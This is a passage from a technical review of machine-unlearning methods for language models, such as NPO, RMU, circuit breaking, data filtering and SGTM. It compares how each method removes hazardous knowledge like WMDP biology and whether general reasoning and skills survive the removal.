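At the start, $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. As the passage becomes less probable, $W$ shrinks towards 0. If $\beta$ is close to 0, $W$ stays near 1 and NPO stays close to gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

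Because $r$ is a ratio for the whole passage, NPO's updates weaken sooner on long passages. If each of 20 tokens becomes only 10% less probable, $r$ falls to $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and with $\beta = 1$ the updates are already down to 22% of their initial strength. NPO, too, aims to make certain words less probable, but to leave sentence structure intact. With a retain term, Zhang and colleagues' model answered questions about the removed authors in fluent sentences with wrong details.

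It is hard to say which of these variants is best, because each team's own method comes out ahead on the measure that the team emphasises. Zhang and colleagues found that, after removing 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term matched the comparison model reasonably well while keeping most of its general performance. Wang and colleagues gave every method a KL term and measured how much of the profiles the model still held. For the authors it was meant to keep, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.66 with WGA, 0.26 with RMU, 0.13 with NPO and zero with gradient ascent. NPO came much closer to WGA on a broader score of general performance, with 0.51 against 0.62. Both teams also worked with invented facts that the model had learned in brief extra training, and these may be easier to remove than a subject it met throughout its original training.

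### RMU

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's output probabilities, while RMU acts on activations partway through the network, a contrast drawn in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a layer. Draw a random vector with entries between 0 and 1, scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* notes, $u$ stays the same throughout the run.
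2. Pass forget-set text through the model and measure how far its activations at the chosen layer are from $c\,u$, where $c$ is a fixed number.
3. Pass retain-set text through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are at that layer.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, changing only the MLP blocks in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

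If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer for text $x$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_F \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_R \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analysed what happens when the first term of RMU's loss succeeds. Every forget-set token then produces nearly the same activation, so the later layers receive almost no information about the passage. The logits vary randomly, the model loses confidence, and its answers are wrong or meaningless. If RMU works as designed, it scrambles activations on one subject and leaves them normal elsewhere.

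The target vector was originally meant to represent ignorance. In an earlier version called CUT, Li and colleagues gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice in, for example, bioterrorism, and another describing it as an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones and steered the model's activations on forget-set text in the resulting direction. They later replaced this direction with a random one, which performed similarly according to the project's code page, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, so the model does not have to resemble a novice to fail the test.

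RMU's effect depends heavily on $c$ and the layer. According to Dang and colleagues, RMU works poorly in the middle and later layers because the forget term does not converge when the activations are longer than $c$. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes another variant, which adds a random vector to the original activation. The resulting target still contains the original signal, so the scrambling is milder.

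To satisfy both terms, the three updated layers have to transform forget-set text and leave retain-set text alone. They can do this only by responding to something that differs between the two, perhaps technical vocabulary or the names of pathogens. A harmless passage about viruses may have the same features, and neither term covers such a passage. The retain term probably accounts for much of RMU's precision. When Wang and colleagues examined the forget term alone, on invented authors, it harmed retained text about as much as it affected the target.

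### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also scrambles activations but does not prescribe a target for them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied it to a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose output the model adds to that of the originals. The adapters sat at six layers spread through the network. One part of the objective keeps retain-set activations as they were. The other part turns forget-set activations until they are at right angles to the originals. For each adapted layer, the objective can be written as

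$$\min_{\theta} \; a\, \mathbb{E}_F \max\!\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(x), h_{\theta_0}(x))\big) + b\, \mathbb{E}_R \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the balance and the cosine is 0 at a right angle.

The aim is to erase any information that later layers could have used from the original activations, but making the new activations perpendicular to the originals does not guarantee this. If each activation had only two numbers, rotating them all by 90° would make each perpendicular to its original but leave the distances between them unchanged, and rotating them back would restore everything. Later layers that rely on the old directions would still fail. RMU's forget term is stricter because it pulls all the activations to one point, which removes the differences between them, at least at that layer.

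### Weight divergence regularisation

Weight divergence regularisation (WDR), from Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), has no forget term. As Wybitul and colleagues formulate it, the model continues training on the retain set while the optimiser moves the weights as far as possible from where they began:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_R(\theta) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

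Here $n$ is the number of weights, and the square root is a typical distance moved per weight. This is the reverse of the third term in Xu and colleagues' general form, which penalises distance.

The WDR formula doesn't refer to biology. The target knowledge should deteriorate because the retain set doesn't preserve it, and so should any other knowledge the retain set doesn't cover. In their experiments, Wybitul and colleagues used the forget set only to decide when to stop. WDR is designed to do damage by displacing weights, so it is the least selective of these methods and fairly close to the random damage suggested earlier as a control. It isn't a perfect substitute, because the retain term still influences the direction in which the weights move.

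The distance a model's weights move is also an unreliable measure of forgetting. Swapping two hidden units in an MLP block, along with all their connections, can change many weights substantially without changing any output. An optimiser taking small steps is unlikely to make that swap, but it may move the weights far in other ways that remove little knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

The remaining methods act while the model is still learning. Data filtering removes documents about the target subject before training and then trains in the ordinary way. If $k(x)$ is 1 for a document that the filter removes and 0 for one that it keeps, the objective is simply

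$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{x \,:\, k(x) = 0} -\log p_\theta(x)$$

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter in two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and any training document with at least two of these terms was flagged. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training data. Their weak filter did the same in the main phase and used the classifier only in a final phase with more scientific text, where it lowered the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

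If the filter catches everything, the model never learns the targeted knowledge and approximates a control that was never trained on it. But filters also remove harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, and that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The model therefore loses anything it would have learned only from the harmless documents.

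### Gradient routing and SGTM

Gradient routing, introduced by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2024, keeps the target documents in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the target subject before training. During training, masks prevent the target documents from changing weights outside that part. Deleting the reserved part after training should then remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

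SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) is Shilov and colleagues' version. In their largest experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which let a token draw information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block with 4,096 hidden units. In Wybitul and colleagues' description of the same design, the reserved part consists of one head and 64 hidden units from every layer. Training follows three routing rules.

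| Training text | What SGTM changes | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | The model runs normally, but SGTM sets the gradients for the main part to zero | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labelled as another subject | SGTM switches the reserved part off while the model makes its prediction | Main part only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Nothing | Both parts |

Write $\theta_B$ for the reserved part, $\theta_M$ for the main part, $\eta$ for the step size and $\ell$ for the prediction error on a text. Ignoring the optimiser's refinements, a labelled biology text gives the update

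$$\theta_B \leftarrow \theta_B - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_B}\, \ell(x;\, \theta_B, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \text{ unchanged}$$

and a text confidently labelled as another subject gives

$$\theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_M}\, \ell(x;\, 0, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_B \text{ unchanged}$$

For an unlabelled text the model updates both parts in the usual way. When training ends, the developer sets $\theta_B = 0$.

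The rule for other subjects trains the main part to work without the reserved part, so zeroing the reserved part at the end should do little general harm. If the two were always used together, the main part might come to depend on the reserved part. On biology texts both parts are used, and the main part already supplies English grammar, so the reserved part mostly needs to learn what the main part lacks, such as the vocabulary and facts of biology. The weak point is unlabelled biology texts, which can add biology knowledge to the main weights, though Shilov and colleagues found that these texts still updated mainly the reserved part.

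The original gradient routing, by Cloud and colleagues, masks the gradients of activations, which cuts off the error signal to earlier layers. It also lets some output weights of the MLP blocks learn from target texts. SGTM instead lets the error signal travel back through the whole network, then masks out the unwanted weight changes just before the update.

The final zeroing is the simplest lesion of all these interventions, because the developer knows exactly which weights are removed and does not adjust the rest to compensate. But the training was designed to make the two parts separable, so a clean result does not show that ordinary training would have separated them. It is also unclear whether such a small reserved part could hold a whole subject in a commercial model, which has many times more parameters and far more varied training data.

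### One harmless sentence under three methods

For example, a developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, using papers on pathogens as the forget set and unrelated Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The original model gives the final word of "A virus can reproduce only inside a living cell" a probability of 0.8, and this sentence is in neither set.

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the words in the pathogen papers, and many of those papers describe viruses multiplying in cells. Each step changes weights that the harmless sentence also uses. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a forget-set passage, the sentence's prediction error changes by roughly

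$$\eta\; g_{\text{sentence}} \cdot g_{\text{forget}}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of the prediction error on that text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the sentence suffers along with the target. The retain term can offset this only so far as the Wikipedia articles use the same weights in the same way. Wybitul and colleagues compare their models at the point where the forget-set error has risen by 0.4, which means that a typical token has kept $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%, of its probability. If the harmless sentence suffers equally, "cell" falls from 0.8 to 0.54. It is still the model's first choice, and a multiple-choice test might not register the loss at all.

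RMU can affect the sentence from the word "virus" onwards. The activations for "A" stay normal because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the updated layers respond to "virus" as they do to the pathogen papers, the activations for the remaining words move towards $c\,u$. The later layers then receive almost the same input as they would for a sentence about vaccines or symptoms, so the model no longer favours "cell" over unrelated words. If the sentence more closely resembles an encyclopedia entry, its activations stay near their old values and the model finishes it correctly. For a sentence between these two cases, the activations may be only partly scrambled.

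For SGTM, the outcome depends on where the fact appeared in the training data. Suppose the target is all of biology, as in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. If the fact appears only in articles labelled as biology, only the reserved part learns it, and zeroing that part removes the fact even though it is harmless. If the fact also appears in a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic that is confidently labelled as non-biology, the main part learns it too and keeps it. Both parts learn from an unlabelled article on medicine. After zeroing, the model may therefore know that viruses need living cells but not how they enter them, because historians mention only the first fact.

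### What each method protects

None of these methods explicitly protects neighbouring knowledge unless the developer includes it in the retain set. When removing biology, Wybitul and colleagues deliberately left medicine, chemistry and earth science out of their retain set to measure the damage to these unprotected fields. The table shows how each method is designed to treat neighbouring knowledge.

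| Method | Intended damage | What it protects explicitly | What it leaves undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | Lower probability of forget-set words | Predictions on the retain set | Neighbouring knowledge outside the retain set, and fluent language on the target subject |
| WGA | The same, with less push on words already improbable | Predictions on the retain set | Neighbouring knowledge outside the retain set |
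| NPO with a retain term | The same, with less push on passages already less probable than before | Predictions on the retain set | Neighbouring knowledge outside the retain set |
| RMU | Scrambled activations on the target subject | Retain-set activations at one layer | Harmless text that resembles the forget set |
| Circuit breaking | Activations turned away from their original directions | Retain-set activations at several layers | Harmless text that resembles the forget set |
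| WDR | Displaced weights | Predictions on the retain set | All other knowledge, related to the target or not |
| Data filtering | Absent knowledge | Nothing beyond ordinary training on the documents it keeps | Harmless facts found mainly in removed documents |
| Gradient routing | Knowledge confined to a part that the developer deletes | Most weights outside the reserved part, against learning from labelled target text | Harmless facts found mainly in labelled target text |
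| SGTM | The same | The main part, against labelled target text, and its ability to work alone on other subjects | Harmless facts found mainly in labelled target text |

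## Does general reasoning survive when a subject is removed?

RMU usually protects a model's activations only on Wikipedia articles, which contain little mathematics and few long arguments. If a model can still reason after losing its knowledge of hazardous biology, this protection probably doesn't fully explain why. The earliest results suggested that models could still reason, but they came from a test that involves little reasoning.

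### The early results for RMU

Zephyr-7B's small loss on MMLU was typical of the three models that Li and colleagues treated with RMU. The table shows chance-corrected losses calculated from their scores, with the raw percentages in brackets.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% (63.7 to 31.2) | 83% (44.0 to 28.2) | 3% (58.1 to 57.1) |
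| Yi-34B | 89% (75.3 to 30.7) | 84% (49.7 to 29.0) | 4% (72.6 to 70.6) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% (74.8 to 34.0) | 79% (52.0 to 30.8) | 3% (68.2 to 67.1) |

The models also remained fluent, with none losing more than a quarter of a point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. Two older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU removed only 11% of the above-chance biology score but 40% of the above-chance MMLU score, while SSD removed 35% and 53%, respectively.

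RMU doesn't always preserve general ability this well. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that RMU lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 59.7% to 27.1%, a loss of 94% of its accuracy above chance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 19%, but it also kept nearly half of its above-chance biology score. The Mistral result is surprising because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the two models probably store biology similarly. The paper's own method, ELM, lowered Mistral's biology score to 28.7% and left its MMLU score at 55.4%. Biology could therefore be removed from Mistral without the collapse in general ability, and the RMU run may simply have had poor settings.

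### Why MMLU reveals little about reasoning

MMLU mixes recall with inference, so its average can hide a loss of reasoning. Dropping to chance on about 3% of the questions would produce Zephyr-7B's one-point fall, if those questions were of average difficulty for the model. If the model was already close to chance on the hardest mathematics, its score there could not have fallen much.

The scoring matters more. Li and colleagues scored MMLU by the most probable letter, as they did WMDP, so the model wrote no working and had to reach the answer in a single pass through its layers. The test therefore didn't measure whether the model could work through a long problem in writing, where later steps rely on earlier results and one mistake can ruin everything after it.

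Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, each step is correct with probability $q$, and the model never notices an error. The chance of a correct solution is then

$$q^n$$

If unlearning lowers $q$ from 0.9995 to 0.997, the chance of answering a one-step question correctly falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the chance of solving a 100-step problem falls from 95% to 74%. The formula exaggerates the damage because real models catch some of their mistakes, but it explains how a model could pass MMLU and fail at long problems.

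### Models that write out their reasoning

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) removed the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP from two smaller models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason. One is based on Llama, with 8 billion parameters, and the other on Qwen, with 14 billion.

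The paper measured reasoning with three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The table gives accuracy in percent. R²MU is the repair the paper proposes.

| Model and treatment | WMDP | MMLU | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
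|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8 | 53.0 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 |
| 8B, R²MU without its mathematics term | 32.4 | 45.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 |
| 14B, original | 75.7 | 73.4 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6 | 68.2 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 |
| 14B, R²MU without its mathematics term | 31.0 | 68.2 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 |
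| 14B, R²MU | 30.7 | 68.4 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 |

RMU clearly harmed the 14B model's reasoning. The model's MATH-500 score fell by 21 points, or about 105 problems, which is far too many to be chance. The other two tests are smaller and less conclusive. Correct answers fell from 16 to 10 on AIME and from about 99 to 80 on GPQA Diamond. There is no good evidence that RMU harmed the 8B model's reasoning. Its MATH-500 score did not fall, and its other results changed by about two AIME problems and six GPQA questions.

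Although the 14B model lost more mathematical reasoning, the 8B model lost more general knowledge, with a chance-corrected loss on MMLU of 25% compared with 11% for the 14B model. Greater overall damage to one model does not easily explain this pattern, but the models come from different developers and may differ in other relevant ways.

NPO did far more damage, and the 14B model scored zero on all three tests after it. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions on GPQA Diamond right, and a model that had only become bad at science would still do about that well. The 14B model must therefore have almost entirely stopped producing usable answers.

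RMU also left some of the target knowledge in the traces. Wang, Fan and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, check whether each trace on a WMDP question contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. After unlearning, the share of such traces was still 20% in the 8B model, down from 72%, and 31% in the 14B model, down from 86%, although both models' final answers were close to guessing.

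They tried two simple ways of stopping these leaks. One inserted an empty reasoning trace at the start of the reply so that the model would skip its reasoning. The other penalised words such as "wait" and "but" on forget-set text, because reasoning models often use them when they reconsider a step. Neither reduced the leaks by much, and the word penalty lowered both models' MATH-500 scores by about another six points. A plausible explanation is that the models use the same words when they check their mathematics, and a penalty learned on hazardous text discouraged checking everywhere.

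### Repairing the damage with mathematics

R²MU adds two terms to RMU's objective:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{trace}} + \beta\, L_{\text{maths}}$$

For $L_{\text{trace}}$, Wang, Fan and colleagues split each forget-set text into pieces, had the model write a reasoning trace about each piece, and scrambled the activations on those traces as RMU does on ordinary text. $L_{\text{maths}}$ is a retain term for worked mathematics. If $r$ is a written solution from LIMO, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then

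$$L_{\text{maths}} = \mathbb{E}_r \lVert h_\theta(r) - h_{\theta_0}(r) \rVert^2$$

so the model has to process those solutions much as it did originally.

With both terms, almost none of the traces leaked. The 8B model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tests returned to 52.6%, compared with 52.7% originally. In the 14B model, RMU had lowered the average from 65.7% to 48.9%, and R²MU brought it back to 63.0%, recovering 84% of the loss. Raising $\beta$, the strength of the protection, from 0.25 to 1 increased the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%.

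The version without $L_{\text{maths}}$ best demonstrates how little MMLU measures reasoning. Without the term, the 8B model's MMLU score was only slightly lower (45.6% rather than 46.4%), but the model scored zero on every reasoning test, compared with an average of 52.6% with the term.

The repair also suggests that these models did not need the hazardous knowledge to reason, since reasoning returned while WMDP accuracy stayed at about 31%. Because $L_{\text{maths}}$ directly protects mathematics, recovery on AIME and MATH-500 shows only that the same weights can support good mathematics and poor knowledge of hazardous biology. Recovery on GPQA Diamond is somewhat better evidence because its science questions are outside the protected material, though the model still answers them with a similar kind of long trace.

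Wang, Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different forget set, STAR-1, which contains about a thousand safety-related prompts with reasoning traces. RMU lowered the 14B model's scores to 33.3% on AIME, 72.2% on MATH-500 and 35.4% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME and MATH-500 scores are almost the same as those after WMDP knowledge was removed. If mathematical reasoning had depended on particular facts about pathogens or computer attacks, a different forget set should have caused a noticeably different loss. Both forget sets contain material about harm, so a harmless one, such as music history, would make a better control.

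### Reasoning about people and pictures

In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods on two multimodal models, which accept images as well as text: LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The methods had to make each model forget a small share of a set of personal profiles with photographs, starting at 5%, and keep the rest.

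Reasoning Capability Retention is the share of a model's written arguments that a judge finds valid and supported by the profile and picture. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, assesses each argument three times and decides by majority. For Qwen, every method that changed the weights lowered this measure on every part of the benchmark, including profiles that the model was supposed to keep. R²MU did particularly badly, and the model's output often degenerated into repetitions of "wait".

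The answers deteriorated less than the arguments did, with Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained profiles falling from 54.1% to 52.8% after R²MU. A short answer can evidently survive when the longer explanation does not, much as MMLU scores survived in the models that failed at mathematics. However, the measure used for the arguments doesn't separate poor reasoning from broken writing, because an argument that repeats one word fails whether or not the model could have worked out the answer. It also relies on one language model judging another, which is less reliable than a mathematics test with known answers.

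R²MU restored reasoning in Wang, Fan and colleagues' experiment but damaged it in this one. This could be because its retain term covers written mathematics, which has little in common with questions about a photograph and a biography. It could also be because Li, Yao and colleagues were testing it against their own method and may not have found its best settings.

Their method, R-MUSE, leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations while the model runs. To avoid disturbing reasoning, they compared activations from step-by-step solutions with those from direct answers, found the directions that distinguish the two, and kept their changes out of those directions. When they removed this safeguard, accuracy on retained profiles dropped to 34.0% and reasoning quality also fell. This might mean that the directions for recalling people and for reasoning overlap. However, the safeguard is also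 used to select which questions to leave alone, so without it the method changes activations on every question. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the overlap or the changes to every question caused the harm.

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used R²MU to make reasoning models forget invented authors. The models then failed to finish a coherent trace on 95–100% of forget-set prompts. When asked what had inspired one author to write about health, a model produced a few unrelated words followed by endless line breaks. These prompts concern the authors the models were meant to forget, so the failures do not measure general reasoning, but they illustrate a risk particular to long outputs. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so abnormal activations produce abnormal text, which can keep the activations abnormal.

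### Does losing facts improve reasoning?

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) propose in *Digital Metabolism* that forgetting facts could help a model reason, because facts take up capacity that it could use for reasoning. Removing them, they suggest, might leave a purer "logic core". They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, by removing 15 facts about which country a city is in.

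They attached a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the activations at layer 20. They trained the probe to identify the facts and the model to make the probe fail. They also penalised the model for answering correctly from memory and rewarded it for answering correctly when the prompt supplied the information. A KL-divergence penalty kept the model's outputs close to the original model's. The model's recall of the facts fell from 100% to 0%, and the probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance for 15 possibilities.

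The evidence that reasoning improved consists of two problems from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for school pupils. The original model solved both correctly. The altered model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1", and Peng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from recall to step-by-step derivation. They report no accuracy on GSM8K for either model. The headings are a change in style, and these examples could not have shown an improvement because the original answers were already correct.

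Peng and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems. The KL term may have made the model more verbose, or some other side effect of training may have changed its style. Geography and arithmetic are different domains, so the link between them is a correlation at best. They note that a causal claim would require removing facts from the same domain as the reasoning and running experiments that isolate each part of the training. They compared the written solutions only with the original model's, although they also had a useful control, a model trained to use supplied information without forgetting anything.

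Their mathematics gives a further reason for doubt. Let $L_{\text{fact}}$ and $L_{\text{logic}}$ be the prediction errors on factual recall and on reasoning. They assume that the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is at most $\delta$ in absolute value. After a step of size $\eta$ along the factual gradient, the reasoning error then changes by at most

$$\eta\,\delta\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{fact}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{logic}}\rVert + O(\eta^2)$$

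If $\delta$ is close to zero, removing facts should barely hurt or help reasoning. The argument would then support separability, but the claimed improvement would need some other explanation. Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.11 between recalling facts and answering from supplied text, but they concede that they did not measure it for arithmetic.

Wang, Fan and colleagues' larger models provide little support either. With R²MU, the 8B model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 38.9% to 40.4%, a gain of about three questions. Its AIME score after the STAR-1 experiment was 36.0%, less than one problem above the original model's. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the method also trained these models to preserve mathematical reasoning.

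### What caused the loss of reasoning?

If a model reasons worse after a subject is removed, it may have used that subject to reason. This happens when the subject is itself a kind of reasoning. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove geometry, number theory, and counting and probability from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. After gradient ascent of moderate strength, the number of correct answers fell by 51% on the target topics (from 45 to 22), by 27% on other competition topics (from 77 to 56) and by 9% on GSM8K (from 188 to 172).

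The losses follow the order expected if the topics share methods, since competition algebra is closer to number theory than GSM8K word problems are. But they also follow the order of difficulty, so the model may have kept more of GSM8K because those problems are easier. Adding a retain term protected the other topics, but the model kept 44 of its 45 correct answers on the target topic. Gradient ascent therefore did not cleanly separate the target topic from the others, though a different method might.

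Hazardous biology and competition mathematics have no such obvious overlap. The 14B model's performance in mathematics fell by almost the same amount when the forget set was changed, and R²MU restored most of the model's reasoning without restoring the hazardous knowledge. The unlearning method is therefore a much more likely cause of the drop than any dependence of reasoning on the removed subject. RMU changes weights in a few early or middle layers, and the model runs those layers thousands of times while writing a long mathematical solution.

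It is harder to tell whether the method damaged individual reasoning steps or only made long outputs more likely to go off course. I think the second explanation better fits the most severe failures, because a score of zero on a four-option test and endless repetition of "wait" look like failures to complete an answer. RMU's partial damage to the 14B model is less clear. If the simple formula given earlier applied, and each solution took 100 steps, a drop of about 0.25% in the reliability of each step would account for the fall on MATH-500. The same score could also result if a fifth of the solutions broke down completely and the rest were unaffected.

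Researchers could separate these possibilities by counting unfinished solutions and scoring the finished ones separately. They could also give the damaged model the first half of a correct solution and ask it to continue. If its accuracy returned to normal in either test, its individual reasoning steps would be largely intact. Comparing short and long problems of similar difficulty would also help, because AIME problems are longer and harder than most MATH-500 problems.

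### Results from larger models

Tests on larger models have mostly measured general knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* reports that Llama-3-70B scored 33.7% on biology and 75.2% on MMLU after unlearning with ELM. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method, UUE, with RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B. UUE lowered scores on hazardous knowledge further than RMU did and preserved slightly more of the MMLU score. But MMLU was again the test of general ability for these models, so the comparison does not show how unlearning affected long reasoning.

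Models of up to 70 billion parameters can keep their general knowledge after the removal of a hazardous subject, at least with a well-tuned method. The best evidence on long reasoning comes from two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, which responded differently to RMU. Larger reasoning models often write longer traces, so a small fault has more chances to cause a wrong answer. They may also be better at correcting their mistakes, so unlearning could harm their reasoning either more or less than that of smaller models.

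## Can a skill be removed while factual knowledge stays?

A model that loses its facts about pathogens but still reasons normally is only half of a double dissociation, since reasoning may just be harder to damage than factual knowledge. The other half would be a copy of the same model that has lost a skill, such as programming, but kept its facts.

The broadest set of results on this question comes from Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), although their paper, *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, was meant to find out what each part of the training data contributes to a model's abilities. Retraining a model without each part would have taken too much compute, so they used unlearning instead. They made 48 copies of Llama-2-7B, removed a different corpus from each, and ran 31 tests covering nine kinds of ability.

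Six of the corpora were large sources, such as Wikipedia, books and the code-sharing site GitHub. Eight were fields of research papers from arXiv, 15 were programming and markup languages, and two were sets of answers from the question site StackExchange. The other 17 were types of algorithm, taken from programming exercises on LeetCode. Each forget set held 2,000 samples, so "removing Wikipedia" means unlearning 2,000 passages from Wikipedia.

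### Alternating damage and repair

Zhao and colleagues alternated between a forget term and a retain term instead of adding them together. They ran gradient ascent on the forget set until the model's perplexity on a sample of other text rose above its original level. They then trained the model normally on 30,000 fresh samples of other text until that perplexity recovered, and went back to gradient ascent.

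Ideally they would have stopped when the model found the target text as surprising as a never-trained control would. They had no such control, so they made a substitute from shuffled text. They cut each target passage into pieces of between 1 and $n$ tokens, put the pieces in random order, and measured the original model's perplexity on the result. Unlearning ended when

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{damaged}}(\text{intact text}) = \text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(\text{shuffled text})$$

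Shuffling a passage destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so they reasoned that a model that reaches this point has completely forgotten the content.

Shuffling also destroys the grammar. A model that had never read any mathematics would still know English, and could predict many of the small words in an article on prime numbers. So the rule probably requires more damage than a control never trained on the subject would show. How much more depends on $n$. The pieces average $(n+1)/2$ tokens, so $2/(n+1)$ of all tokens follow an unrelated piece, which is half of them if $n$ is 3 and a tenth if $n$ is 19.

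Two models can also reach the same perplexity with different damage. A rise of 1.6 in average prediction error could mean that every token became five times less probable, or that one token in ten became about ten million times less probable while the rest stayed the same. Gradient ascent tends to cause the second kind, which looks more like a ban on certain words than ignorance of a subject.

### What went with mathematics

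To check the method, Zhao and colleagues removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured perplexity on nine subjects. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Wikipedia subject | Before | After | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (target) | 5.60 | 28.14 | 402% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
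| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

The order is what most people would expect, with physics the most affected after mathematics. The figures don't support the clean division Zhao and colleagues make, in which the first four neighbours are degraded and psychology, history, law and linguistics are unaffected. Psychology's rise is closer to that of economics than to that of law and, measured by prediction error, is about two thirds of biology's. Only linguistics could fairly count as unaffected.

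The repair phase did not prevent these losses, although it was meant to restore perplexity on other text. It used a random sample of a huge, varied corpus in which encyclopedia articles on any one subject are rare, so overall perplexity could recover while the model stayed worse on physics.

Perplexity on mathematics articles is also a poor measure of whether a model can still do mathematics. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, are a better guide. When Zhao and colleagues removed arXiv's mathematics papers from a model, its score fell from 16.5% to 13.1%. But it fell to 12.6% when they removed quantitative biology papers instead, and to 12.0% when they removed statistics papers. The drops were therefore probably not caused by the loss of mathematical content in particular.

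### Which abilities fell with code

The algorithm removals look more like the missing half of the double dissociation, in which a model loses a skill but keeps its factual knowledge. Across the 17 copies, scores on two tests of writing short Python programs fell from 12.8% to between 0 and 6.1% (HumanEval) and from 17.0% to between 6.2% and 10.0% (MBPP). GSM8K scores also fell, to between 11.0% and 13.5%. Scores on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, never dropped by more than one point from the original 45.9%.

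Other skills did suffer, including reading comprehension. Scores on the middle-school part of RACE, a four-option reading test, fell from 40.4% to between 28.7% and 33.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Throughout the study, Zhao and colleagues found that removing programming languages often harmed the understanding of ordinary text. They suggest that code helps a model learn how things in a text relate to one another.

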